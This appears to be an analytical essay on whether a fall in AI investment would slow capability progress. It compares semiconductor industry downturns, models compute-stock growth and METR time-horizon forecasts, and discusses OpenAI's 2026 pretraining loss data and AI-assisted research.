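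Events in the autumn only partly support it. CoreWeave, which runs the kind of debt-heavy data center business they considered fragile, did much worse than the average chip company. But Nvidia's shares fell by more than 30 percent, even though it belongs to the layer they considered best supported. Some of Nvidia's trouble concerned its management and national security, which their checks do not cover.

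### The market falls of October to December 2026

AI shares fell several times that autumn for different reasons, and weak AI sales were the main one only in December. The first reason was higher borrowing costs. War in Iran and high oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest level in more than 20 years, and investors began to doubt the most indebted builders. In the month to October 23, an index of chipmakers' shares fell 14 percent and CoreWeave's shares fell more than 38 percent. Dan Greenhaus, an investment strategist quoted by Ma, did not see this as the start of a bust. He pointed out that investors had spent three years treating each new sign of weakness as the end of the boom, and that the largest maker of AI chips still reported strong demand. But he did not think the most speculative projects could find money indefinitely if rates kept rising.

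Alphabet's shares fell 12.64 percent on October 29, their largest one-day fall ever, after it reported spending more on equipment than its operations brought in. EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026) also mentions doubts about returns on search advertising. Google Cloud's revenue had doubled, so investors were selling despite strong AI sales. Amazon's shares dropped about 7 percent in late trading that evening, although AWS had just had its fastest growth in nearly five years.

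Nvidia's fall lasted longer. Its shares reached a record on October 6 and lost more than 30 percent, or nearly $2 trillion, over the next six weeks. Jensen Huang, who had led the company for 33 years, resigned on November 12, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public on December 3. Nvidia's shares fell another 8 percent the next day, and CoreWeave's fell 12 percent. Forlini attributes both declines to the hearing and to the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing.

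Private funding was shrinking before share prices fell. Minevich puts worldwide AI funding at $239.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $153.1 billion in the second and $103.3 billion in the third, a fall of 57 percent in six months. A few very large deals dominate these totals, so a quarter without them can look like a collapse. Anthropic's share sale alone was nearly as large as the third-quarter total. By the end of October, the hyperscalers had lowered the upper end of their combined spending plans for 2026 by only $5 billion, and Microsoft made that cut because suppliers had delivered capacity late.

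## Semiconductors: technical progress through repeated busts

For sixty years, chipmakers have improved their products every two or three years, sold each improvement as soon as it was ready and spent much of the income on the next one, which is how AI companies would work under the steady-revenue claim. American chip companies spent $119.5 billion on research, factories and equipment in 2024, about 38 percent of their sales, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook*. Most of that money came from customers, whereas OpenAI's customers cover less than half of its costs. Yet Hutcheson (2026), in *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry*, counts 14 downturns since 1963, about one every four and a half years.

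### How one generation of chips paid for the next

A chip is a piece of silicon covered with transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who soon afterward co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. He later changed this to every two years, and engineers now use "Moore's law" for the regular shrinking and cheapening of transistors. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains the economics with a simple formula:

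cost per transistor = cost of processing a given area of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing technology cut the width of the smallest feature on a chip by about 30 percent, so a transistor took up about half (0.7 × 0.7) of its former area. The cost of processing silicon rose only slowly, partly because manufacturers occasionally moved to larger silicon discs, so the cost of a transistor roughly halved as well. Until the mid-1990s a new generation arrived about every three years, which lowered the cost of a transistor by about 21 percent a year. From then until 2014 one arrived every two years, which implies a fall of almost 30 percent a year.

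Customers had an immediate reason to buy each new generation of chips. Smaller transistors also switched faster and used less power, so existing programs ran faster without being rewritten. Computer makers, the chip industry's largest customers, could therefore sell new machines to people who already owned one. Progress in chips also helped research directly, because cheaper computers lowered the cost of designing the next generation.

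### Sales in six downturns

The table gives worldwide chip sales in billions of dollars. The 1985 figures come from Time's *America's Chips Are Down*, and the 1985 total is an estimate made before the year ended. The other figures are totals from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body. They appear in Tech Monitor, the Los Angeles Times (2001), Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market* (2002), CDRinfo (2020), and the SIA's own *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009* (2010) and *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023* (2024).

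| Downturn | Sales before | Sales at the low | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 26 (1984) | 21.6 | −17% |
| 1996–98 | 144.4 (1995) | 125.6 (1998) | −13% |
| 2001 | 204 (2000) | 139 | −32% |
| 2009 | 248.6 (2008) | 226.3 | −9% |
| 2019 | 469 (2018) | 412.1 | −12% |
| 2023 | 574.1 (2022) | 526.8 | −8% |

Annual totals understate some of these falls. Monthly sales fell 45 percent from peak to low in the dot-com bust and 39 percent in the financial crisis, according to Wolf Street's *Did Someone Turn Off the Spigot?* The financial crisis looks mild in the table because sales collapsed at the end of 2008 and had largely recovered by the end of 2009.

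In 1985, chip sales fell even though the main market for chips was still growing. Experts had expected sales of personal computers to double that year, but Time reported that even a 30 percent rise would be a good result. Chipmakers had built factories and hired workers to meet the expected doubling. The accelerator effect caused the fall in chip sales, and overbuilding made it worse.

Industry forecasters did not predict the falls. In 1996 the SIA predicted that sales would reach $234.5 billion by 1999, according to Tech Monitor, but in 1998 they were only about half that. In February 2001 the Los Angeles Times reported that growth that year could slip to 10 percent, but sales then fell by a third.

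Sales recovered after every bust and eventually passed their earlier peak. By March 2026 they were about $116 billion a month, 88 percent more than a year earlier, according to YCharts' *Worldwide Semiconductor Billings* (2026). Chipmakers now sell almost as much in a month as they did in all of 2001. Aasholm noted in *The deconstruction of a Semiconductor Cycle* (2025) that sales would have peaked at the end of 2025 if the industry had kept to its usual 16-quarter cycle, but wondered whether the cycle still existed. WSTS, which compiles the industry's sales statistics, forecasts that the market will grow another 27 percent in 2027, to $1.9 trillion, largely because of AI. A peak may still come, however, and Hutcheson warns against taking the milder cycles since 2010 as proof that the industry has changed permanently.

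### The memory-chip cycle

Sales of memory chips swing the most. Chips of the same type from different makers are nearly interchangeable, so customers buy whichever is cheapest. In 1998, sales of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, fell 29.5 percent, while sales of processors and communications chips rose 7.7 percent (Los Angeles Times, *Chip Sales Decline Is Biggest Since '85*). In 2023, chip revenue fell 37.5 percent at Samsung, the largest memory maker, and rose 56.4 percent at Nvidia (Gartner, 2024).

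The cycle begins with a shortage. Demand for computers or phones jumps, and memory makers cannot quickly raise output because a new factory takes about two years to build and equip. Customers bid up the price and order more than they need. Before the glut of 1985, a market researcher told Time, each of 60 companies that copied IBM's personal computer expected to win 22 percent of the market, which adds up to 13 times the whole market. He was probably exaggerating, but Intel reported that customers who had ordered heavily in 1983 and 1984 were left with too much stock.

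High prices make a new factory look profitable to every memory maker at once, and each decides whether to build without knowing exactly what its competitors will build. The new factories then open at about the same time. Makers also move to a new generation of technology that fits about twice as many bits on the same area of silicon, so supply would grow even without new factories. When the boom of 1983–84 ended, the price of a common memory chip fell from nearly $40 to as little as $5.

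Prices can fall below cost and stay there because a factory is expensive to build but fairly cheap to run. Suppose a chip costs $8 to make, $5 for the factory and $3 for materials, power and staff. At a market price of $5, the maker loses $3 on every chip. But stopping production would save only $3 a chip and lose $5 in sales, so the maker keeps producing until the price drops below $3. Its competitors face the same choice, so supply stays high and the glut continues. In 2008, memory makers shipped far more bits than the year before, yet their revenue fell more steeply than any other chipmakers', according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Fell by 2.8 Percent in 2008*.

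Eventually some companies go bankrupt or leave the business. Intel, which had sold the first commercial DRAM chips, stopped making them in 1985, and the German memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in early 2009. That June, the equipment makers' trade body expected 35 chip factories to close, up from 19 the year before, and memory capacity to shrink by 5 to 7 percent, according to Semiconductor Digest (2009). The survivors stop ordering new factories, growing demand uses up the spare capacity, and the next shortage begins.

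Analysts disagree about how much to blame overbuilding. An analysis in Electronic Design attributes the downturns of 1970, 1985, 2000, 2009 and 2015 to weak demand and the others to over-investment. Hutcheson finds that overspending before a downturn poorly predicts its severity. He blames the long delay between spending and output, combined with unexpected swings in demand. These explanations overlap, because the delay is why a wrong forecast leaves companies with factories they don't need. But if Hutcheson is right, the chip industry does not fit the BIS working paper's model, in which bigger booms lead to deeper busts.

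### What chipmakers cut in 2001 and 2009

Chip sales fell by an average of 8 percent in the 14 downturns Hutcheson identified, and sales of chipmaking equipment fell by an average of 20 percent. Research held up much better than equipment. The table shows worldwide changes from the year before.

| | 2001 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | −32% | −9% |
| Capital spending | −29% | −45% |
| Equipment, the largest part of capital spending | −37% | −46% |
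| Research and development | −10% | −10% |

The 2001 spending figures come from Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002). The 2009 figures come from CRN's *Gartner: Semiconductor Capital Spending Bottoms Out In 2009* and Semiconductor Digest (2010). The research figures come from the market research firm IC Insights' *Industry R&D Spending To Rise 9% After Hitting Record in 2021* (2022).

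The cuts of 2001 followed a building boom. Worldwide spending on chipmaking equipment nearly doubled in 2000, from $25 billion to $48 billion, according to a talk by SIA president George Scalise summarized in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004). Most of the excess went to foundries, which make chips designed by other companies, and when he spoke in 2001 they were using only 30 to 40 percent of their capacity.

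Chipmakers' spending fell in 2009 for the second year in a row. Gartner's estimates, reported in domain-b's *Global economic squeeze leads 26-per cent decline in 2008 semiconductor capital equipment spending* (2008), imply that it was about $63 billion in 2007. By 2009 it had fallen roughly 62 percent, to about $24 billion, which is more than the 50 percent fall Grunewald requires for an AI winter.

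In 2001, research spending fell by about a third of the percentage that sales did, so its share of sales rose. In 2009, it fell about as much as sales but much less than capital spending. Worldwide research spending fell in only two other years between the 1980s and 2021, by 1 percent in both 2002 and 2019.

These busts were also short. IC Insights' *Five of the past six semiconductor industry capex downturns have lasted two years* (2019) found six periods since 1983 in which capital spending fell by more than 10 percent, none longer than two years. Up to 2010, spending always rose by at least 45 percent in the second year after a cut. After the financial crisis, sales of chipmaking equipment rose 148 percent in 2010, the largest increase on record (SEMI, 2011). By comparison, spending on British railways stayed low for about ten years.

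### Whether chips kept improving

Flamm reproduces figures that Intel gave its shareholders for the generations of chips it introduced between 2002 and 2014. Area and cost per transistor are relative to 2002.

| First year of sale | Generation (nanometers) | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 | 1 | 1 |
| 2004 | 90 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
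| 2008 | 45 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 2012 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The financial crisis did not disrupt this schedule. Cost per transistor fell 15 percent a year between 2006 and 2008 and 16 percent a year between 2008 and 2010. Flamm suspects that Intel based its area figures on a long-term trend instead of actual averages, because they fall by exactly the same proportion in five consecutive generations. The dates when Intel began to sell each generation are firmer evidence because they were public.

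Progress also continued through the bust of 2001. Intel kept introducing a new generation every two years, and its manufacturing cost per transistor on leading processors fell by about 35 percent a year from 1995 to 2005, with no interruption in 2001. The table shows a much slower decline, so the two sets of figures must measure different things, but neither shows a slowdown during a bust.

Processor prices fell less steadily than the technology improved. Adjusted for quality, they fell about 63 percent a year from 1994 to 2001 and about 40 percent a year from 2001 to 2004. Much of the slowdown came from changes in profit margins. Intel's margin shrank in the 2001 slump and then recovered, so for a few years customers received less of the gain from cheaper manufacturing. A forecaster who judged technical progress by chip prices alone would have wrongly concluded that it had slowed sharply.

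Processors did improve more slowly after 2000. On a standard test of everyday computing tasks, Intel's desktop processors improved by 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, 33 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and 17 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Engineers had to stop raising clock speeds in about 2004 because smaller, more tightly packed transistors gave off more heat than ordinary cooling could remove. Heat explains the later slowdown well, but the first drop began with the bust of 2001, so weaker demand may have contributed to it. The test also changed in 2000, which makes the comparison less exact.

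Economists still disagree about how quickly processor prices fell after the mid-2000s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel found that prices, adjusted for performance, kept falling rapidly, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. Flamm thinks this result is most likely a statistical error caused by leaving out relevant chip features.

### Why progress held

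A chipmaker that stops expanding can still move to the next generation of chips, because it can often do so by replacing some of the equipment in its existing factories instead of building new ones. In 2009, makers of processors and similar chips cut their capital spending by 26 percent and spent most of the rest on such upgrades. Memory makers, who were losing the most money, cut theirs by 54 percent.

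Upgrading also helps a company survive a glut. In the earlier example, every maker spends $3 a chip on materials, power and staff, so all of them stop selling when the price falls below $3. A company whose new equipment cuts that spending to $2 can keep selling until the price falls below $2. This gives strong companies a reason to invest in a slump. Intel's capital spending rose in 2001, although its revenue fell by about a fifth. In February 2009 it announced that it would spend $7 billion over two years to prepare its American factories for the generation of chips it began to sell in 2010.

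The industry's progress did not depend on any one company. After Intel left the memory business in 1985, its manufacturing fell behind that of the DRAM makers. Flamm estimates that it was two years behind in 1989 and three in 1991, and that it did not catch up until 1997. American chipmakers as a whole lost 19 percentage points of world market share in the 1980s, which the SIA attributes to Japanese competition and the recession of 1985–86. Computer makers could still buy better memory chips throughout this period because Japanese companies made them.

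Customers and suppliers also planned around a common schedule. Each generation needs new optical systems, materials and design software, usually from different companies, and a machine that arrives a year before the others is of little use. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored a "road map" of the technologies the industry would need and when, which later became international. Flamm credits this coordination with helping to shorten the time between generations from three years to two. A company that delayed its part of the work in a downturn risked missing a generation that its competitors would reach on time.

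Governments helped to set this up but paid for little of the research during the busts. The US government covered about half of SEMATECH's budget from 1987 to 1996. By 2001 the consortium was spending $140 million a year of its member companies' money, and two other joint programs spent $62 million. Together, the three equaled about 1.5 percent of American chip companies' research spending, judging by the SIA's figures. In his 2001 talk, Scalise said industry-funded research was less stable because companies tend to cut it in downturns, while a government can keep its funding steady. He was asking for more federal money, but the 10 percent cuts of 2001 and 2009 support his point.

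### Rising costs and physical limits

Each improvement took more research than the last. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase of about 7 percent a year. Chip sales grew 6.8 percent a year between 2001 and 2024, slightly too slowly to pay for researchers to increase at that rate, even if their salaries never rose. Companies made up the difference by spending a larger share of sales on research, which they can do for decades but not forever. That share rose from 7–8 percent around 1980 to 17.5 percent in 2008 and 2009, according to Design & Reuse.

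The two-year schedule ended after 2014. Intel then took about five years to release its next generation. By then, further shrinking had stopped making transistors reliably cheaper. Some foundries acknowledged that their newest transistors cost more than the old ones, and designing an advanced chip cost about $270 million, up from less than $30 million ten years earlier. Nvidia and AMD, another designer of graphics chips, skipped a generation.

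This slowdown did not follow a collapse in spending. Capital spending fell only 1 percent in 2015 and rose 4 percent in 2016. Research spending did grow more slowly in the later 2010s, which IC Insights attributes partly to economic uncertainty and company mergers, and this may have contributed to the slowdown. But the physical obstacles came first and are a better explanation. Progress had kept its pace through the investment collapses of 2001 and 2009, then slowed in years without such a collapse.

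### Whether AI labs could protect research in the same way

A chipmaker that cancels a factory can keep nearly all of its researchers working. AI labs would find it harder to separate research from capital spending, because their experiments need large amounts of the same compute that serves customers. Canceling a data center may therefore mean canceling experiments too.

An AI lab that loses customers can use its idle chips for experiments, whereas a memory maker could do little research with an idle production line. If the lab has already signed contracts for the compute, those experiments add little to its costs. A glut would also lower the price of renting more. So a fall in sales could leave a lab with more compute for research, as long as it could still pay its bills.

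OpenAI would be the least able to keep paying for research through a slump like the chip industry's. In 2001, chip sales fell 32 percent and the industry cut research by 10 percent. For a company that had spent 15 percent of its sales on research, that would raise the share to about 20 percent, which it could manage for a year or two. OpenAI depends on investors to fund its research even when sales are good. Anthropic is in a stronger position because its customers cover nearly all of its costs. Google can also draw on its advertising profits, much as Intel drew on its processor business in 2001 and 2009.

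## What a fall in AI spending would do to capability progress

If AI companies halved their spending on chips next year, they would still have more compute at the end of the year than at the start. Chips from earlier years would keep working, and each dollar would buy more compute than before. Capability would therefore probably keep improving after a collapse in investment, but more slowly. The size of the slowdown would depend on how closely progress follows compute, which researchers dispute.

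### How the compute stock responds

The compute stock is all the AI computing power installed at a given time. Suppose companies spend $25 billion on chips in year 1, double their spending every year, and retire chips after five years. A dollar buys 40 percent more compute each year. One unit of compute is what $1 billion buys in year 1.

| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Compute per $ billion | Compute bought |
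|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1.00 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.40 | 70 |
| 3 | 100 | 1.96 | 196 |
| 4 | 200 | 2.74 | 549 |
| 5 | 400 | 3.84 | 1,537 |

The stock at the end of year 5 is 2,376 units, and companies bought almost two-thirds of it in the last year. In year 6, owners retire the 25 units from year 1. If spending doubles again, to $800 billion, it buys 4,303 units and the stock grows 180 percent. If spending instead halves to $200 billion, it buys 1,076 units and the stock still grows 44 percent. Even if companies bought no chips in year 6, the stock would shrink by only 1 percent, because the retired chips are few and slow.

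A long slump does more damage. Suppose spending followed the path of British railway investment after 1847, falling 78 percent in five years. The stock would still more than triple, but its annual growth would slow from 67 percent in the first year to 4 percent in the fifth. If spending had kept doubling, the stock would have grown 172-fold over the same period.

The assumed gain of 40 percent a year is slightly too high. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, puts the average gain in chip performance per dollar at 30 percent a year. Single generations can improve faster. Nvidia's B100 offered about 1.7 times the performance of the H100 at a similar price a year and a half later, a gain of 42 percent a year. With a gain of 30 percent, the stock in the example would still grow 39 percent after spending halved.

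The example also assumes a faster boom than the real one. Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock of leading AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year. If chips improved by 30 percent a year, spending must have grown about 77 percent a year. If spending halved after five such years, the stock would then grow 35 percent instead of 130 percent. These averages date from before the shortages of 2026. In a glut, chips would probably become cheaper, so the remaining money would buy more.

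The largest training runs could grow faster than installed computing capacity for a while. According to Epoch AI, a single leading run uses only about 2.5 percent of that capacity, and the compute in such runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If capacity grew 35 percent a year and the largest run kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the run would need 8 percent of all capacity after one year, 28 percent after two and 93 percent after three. Long before then, a lab would have to outbid everyone else who wanted the chips, at a time when investors had become reluctant to fund it.

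### From compute to longer tasks

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months.

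Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its training methods. Labs improve these methods by running experiments, which also need compute, and new ideas may become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the methods eventually improve at a rate proportional to that growth rate. If labs also split their research compute between experiments and training in constant shares, training compute multiplied by method quality grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of total research compute.

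Both horizons and research compute grew at nearly constant rates up to 2025, which let the researchers estimate the proportion from past data:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Growth here means the number of doublings a year. If compute doubles half as often, the horizon does too, and its doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

Applying this formula to the compute-stock example gives a rough forecast for different cuts, assuming the labs' research compute grows at the same rate as the whole stock.

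| Spending in year 6 | Growth of the compute stock | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles to $800 billion | 180% | 7 months |
| Stays at $400 billion | 89% | 11 months |
| Halves to $200 billion | 44% | 20 months |
| Falls to $100 billion | 22% | 37 months |

If AI spending stays flat, progress slows by more than a third, although flat spending scores zero on Grunewald's scale for an AI winter. If spending halves, which just meets his definition of a winter, progress slows by almost two-thirds, but horizons still grow about 50 percent a year.

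Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's plans. They reconstructed the company's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and took its projected spending up to 2030 from a September 2025 news report. They assumed chips would keep improving at their past rate. Under those plans, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

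Even this mild slowdown, in which OpenAI never cuts its spending, causes long delays. AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the old trend implies. The delay at 80 percent is longer because a model's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon, so more of the required growth falls in the slow years after 2028.

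OpenAI's plans have changed since then. The headline of the 2025 news report put the company's computing bill at $350 billion, while OpenAI's July 2026 investor presentation projected $856 billion through 2030. The two totals may cover different things, but the forecast delays assume a slowdown taken from an old plan.

### How well the formula holds up

The researchers tested one part of their model on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods to train models of different sizes, so differences in capability within a family should mainly reflect compute. Across 30 data points, the time horizon rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate, becoming about 2.8 times as long for each tenfold increase in compute. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the groups, and 95 percent after adjusting for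 how efficiently each developer had divided its compute between model size and data.

Two families is a small sample, and the curve flattened slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability would arrive seven years late instead of two.

The model's weakest assumption is that compute alone drives improvements in methods. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model, which changes the result only slightly. Halving compute growth then slows horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

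But in that calculation, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. By the same formula, if research compute had been growing three- to fivefold a year, research labor would have to grow five- to eightfold a year to offset a halving of compute growth. No company can hire that fast, but AI systems that do useful research might add labor at that rate. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much of the research AI can do.

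The assumption of constant growth also fits recent data poorly. *METR Time Horizons* reports METR's later estimate that horizons have doubled about every 3.5 months among models released since 2024, roughly a tenfold increase each year. If compute growth did not speed up to match, the ratio in the formula is not constant. Starting from a 3.5-month doubling time, halving spending in the example would lengthen the doubling time to about ten months, close to the pace of 2019 to 2025. AI systems would also pass more milestones before any slowdown began, which would shorten the delays.

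In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress also sped up on three of four indexes around the time that labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on programming problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Labs had found a more productive way to use compute, so capability could grow faster without faster growth in spending.

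That may have been a single gain. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. He thinks Anthropic could have made the same step later than OpenAI, in which case its speedup would be little evidence that AI is doing the research.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining

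In November 2026 OpenAI published data that looked like a much larger acceleration. The data concern pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how these predictions are scored, using the sentence "I really like chocolate." The tester shows the model the first three words and records the probability it gives to "chocolate." The tester repeats this for every piece of text, then averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities to get the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Lower is better, and a model that gave probability 1 to every correct next piece would score zero.

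*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they typically gave the right answer a probability of 37 and 40 percent. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50 percent, and thinks a burst of basic advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

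*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would predict a slowdown, because each equal drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last.

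If OpenAI lowered its models' losses without using much more compute, its progress would depend less on money than it did before. The published data don't show how much more compute it used. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute instead of time, because larger training runs may explain the lower losses.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks that it partly did. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It then ran larger and larger training runs on compute that it already had. The five or six months between the first of these models and GPT-6.2 leave room for that, since outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest run takes three or four months. Much of the jump would then be a one-time catch-up.

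The early part of the record supports this reading. Loss dropped 0.08 in about a year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would have taken more than three and a half years at METR's slow rate of 0.022 a year. The slow rate is therefore an average of one large jump and a long flat stretch, and the 2026 jump looks less extraordinary beside the earlier one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the flat stretch, in which GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before. He also relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

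If gw is right, the episode also shows how progress could continue into an investment slump. A lab with unused capacity and a backlog of research ideas can keep releasing much better models for months without buying anything new, until it uses them up.

### Progress outside pretraining

Capability rose steeply while OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training, the later stages in which labs teach a pretrained model to reason, write code and follow instructions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. On a measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, although the two had nearly equal pretraining losses. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, accounts for much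 of the difference. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out this stage.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this contribution for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good pretraining, capability improved 52 percent as fast as among the best open models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, a lab that could not afford a larger pretraining run might keep about half its pace. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of compute, so a lab that lost most of its money would lose some of this half too.

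### AI that does AI research

Labs may need less compute for research if AI systems help them get more out of each experiment. For example, if AI became good enough at choosing experiments, a lab might learn as much as before with half the experimental compute.

A gain of that size could make up for a large cut in compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that OpenAI uses about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs, which leaves nine-tenths for experiments and other research. On that split, a lab with 100 units of research compute would have 90 for experiments. After the gain, it could learn as much from 45 units as it had from 90 and still train a model of the same size with the other 10, so it could lose 45 percent of its research compute and get the same research done.

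This calculation may overstate how well the lab would do, because its researchers may already use AI to choose experiments, in which case the trend already includes part of the gain. Steady research would also not produce steady progress if ideas become harder to find, a possibility the time-horizon model allows for.

Davidson (2026), who studies how AI might speed up its own development, thinks this has begun. He writes in *Updates from METR report* that progress is about twice as fast because AI contributed more research labor, and that a shortage of compute hasn't prevented this. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims that compute limits progress, but that compute could still become a limit later.

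In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) also examines a reason why money might stay important. Many improved methods pay off only in large training runs. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a method makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A lab that could no longer afford larger runs would gain little from such a method. Davidson expects this effect to be small, but he is guessing about how AI companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

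### Customers and researchers share the same chips

If investors lose patience, labs may also change how they use the compute they have. Epoch AI describes a possible downturn in which companies cut back on compute for training and concentrate on running cheaper models. Research on an AI system that can do AI research may earn nothing for years, while an agent that answers customers' complaints can earn money this quarter. A lab whose backers want profits soon has reason to move staff and chips from that kind of research to products like the agent.

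Strong customer demand can worsen the squeeze on research compute. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 70 to serve customers and 30 for research, a split within the range Epoch AI reports for large developers. Investment then falls, but the lab's compute still grows 44 percent, to 144 units.

| Growth in compute needed for customers | Left for research | Change in research compute |
|---|---|---|
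| 30% | 53 | +77% |
| 60% | 32 | +7% |
| 100% | 4 | −87% |

The lab with the most loyal and demanding customers has the least compute left for research. In a boom, it would borrow or sell shares to buy more chips. In a slump, it might have to turn customers away or raise prices instead. More efficient models would leave more compute for research by serving the same customers with less. Steady revenue would keep such a lab in business, but its research could still slow sharply.

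The pressure to cut research also has limits. New models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so a lab that neglected research would soon have a weaker product to sell. During their busts, chipmakers cut spending on research far less than spending on factories. A government that considered AI strategically important might also support a lab that private investors had abandoned.

### Two recent falls in AI investment

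AI investment has fallen steeply twice in recent years, and capability kept rising both times. Investment fell about 49 percent between 2014 and 2015, while image recognition was improving quickly. It fell again after the 2021 boom in technology shares. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, worldwide corporate investment in AI fell roughly 44 percent, from about $360 billion in 2021 to about $200 billion in 2023, then rose to $252 billion in 2024.

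OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during the second fall in spending. Time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with no visible pause. Training compute for leading models kept growing four- to fivefold a year through both falls, as it had since 2010.

These cases are weak evidence that progress survives a loss of funding, because the figures mostly don't measure the spending that progress depends on. Stanford's total covers acquisitions, share offerings, minority stakes and private investment, but not what technology companies spend on their own data centers. When interest rates rise and companies stop buying each other, the total drops even if no one cancels an order for chips. Investors were also moving money toward the most promising work. Stanford's 2024 edition put funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, at about $25 billion in 2023, nearly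 eight times as much as in 2022.

Private funding fell again in 2026, by 57 percent between the first and third quarters. In the same months, the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than ever. Orders for chips and data centers are therefore a better early warning of a slowdown than totals of "AI investment." The compute used to train leading models has not had a sustained fall since 2010, so nobody has yet observed how one would affect capability.

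### What forecasting models assume about money

*GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a 2025 paper from Epoch AI, presents one of the most detailed models of how AI investment leads to progress. In the model, investment buys chips and better methods, which together determine how many of the economy's tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and the economy reinvests part of the extra output in AI. This resembles the loop in the steady-revenue claim, but on the scale of the whole economy.

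In the model, one benevolent planner makes every investment decision to maximize the long-run value of consumption, and in the basic version this planner foresees the future perfectly. There are no competing companies, prices, interest rates, lenders or shareholders. Nobody can panic, run out of cash or refuse to renew a loan, so a financial bust cannot happen, whatever numbers a user enters.

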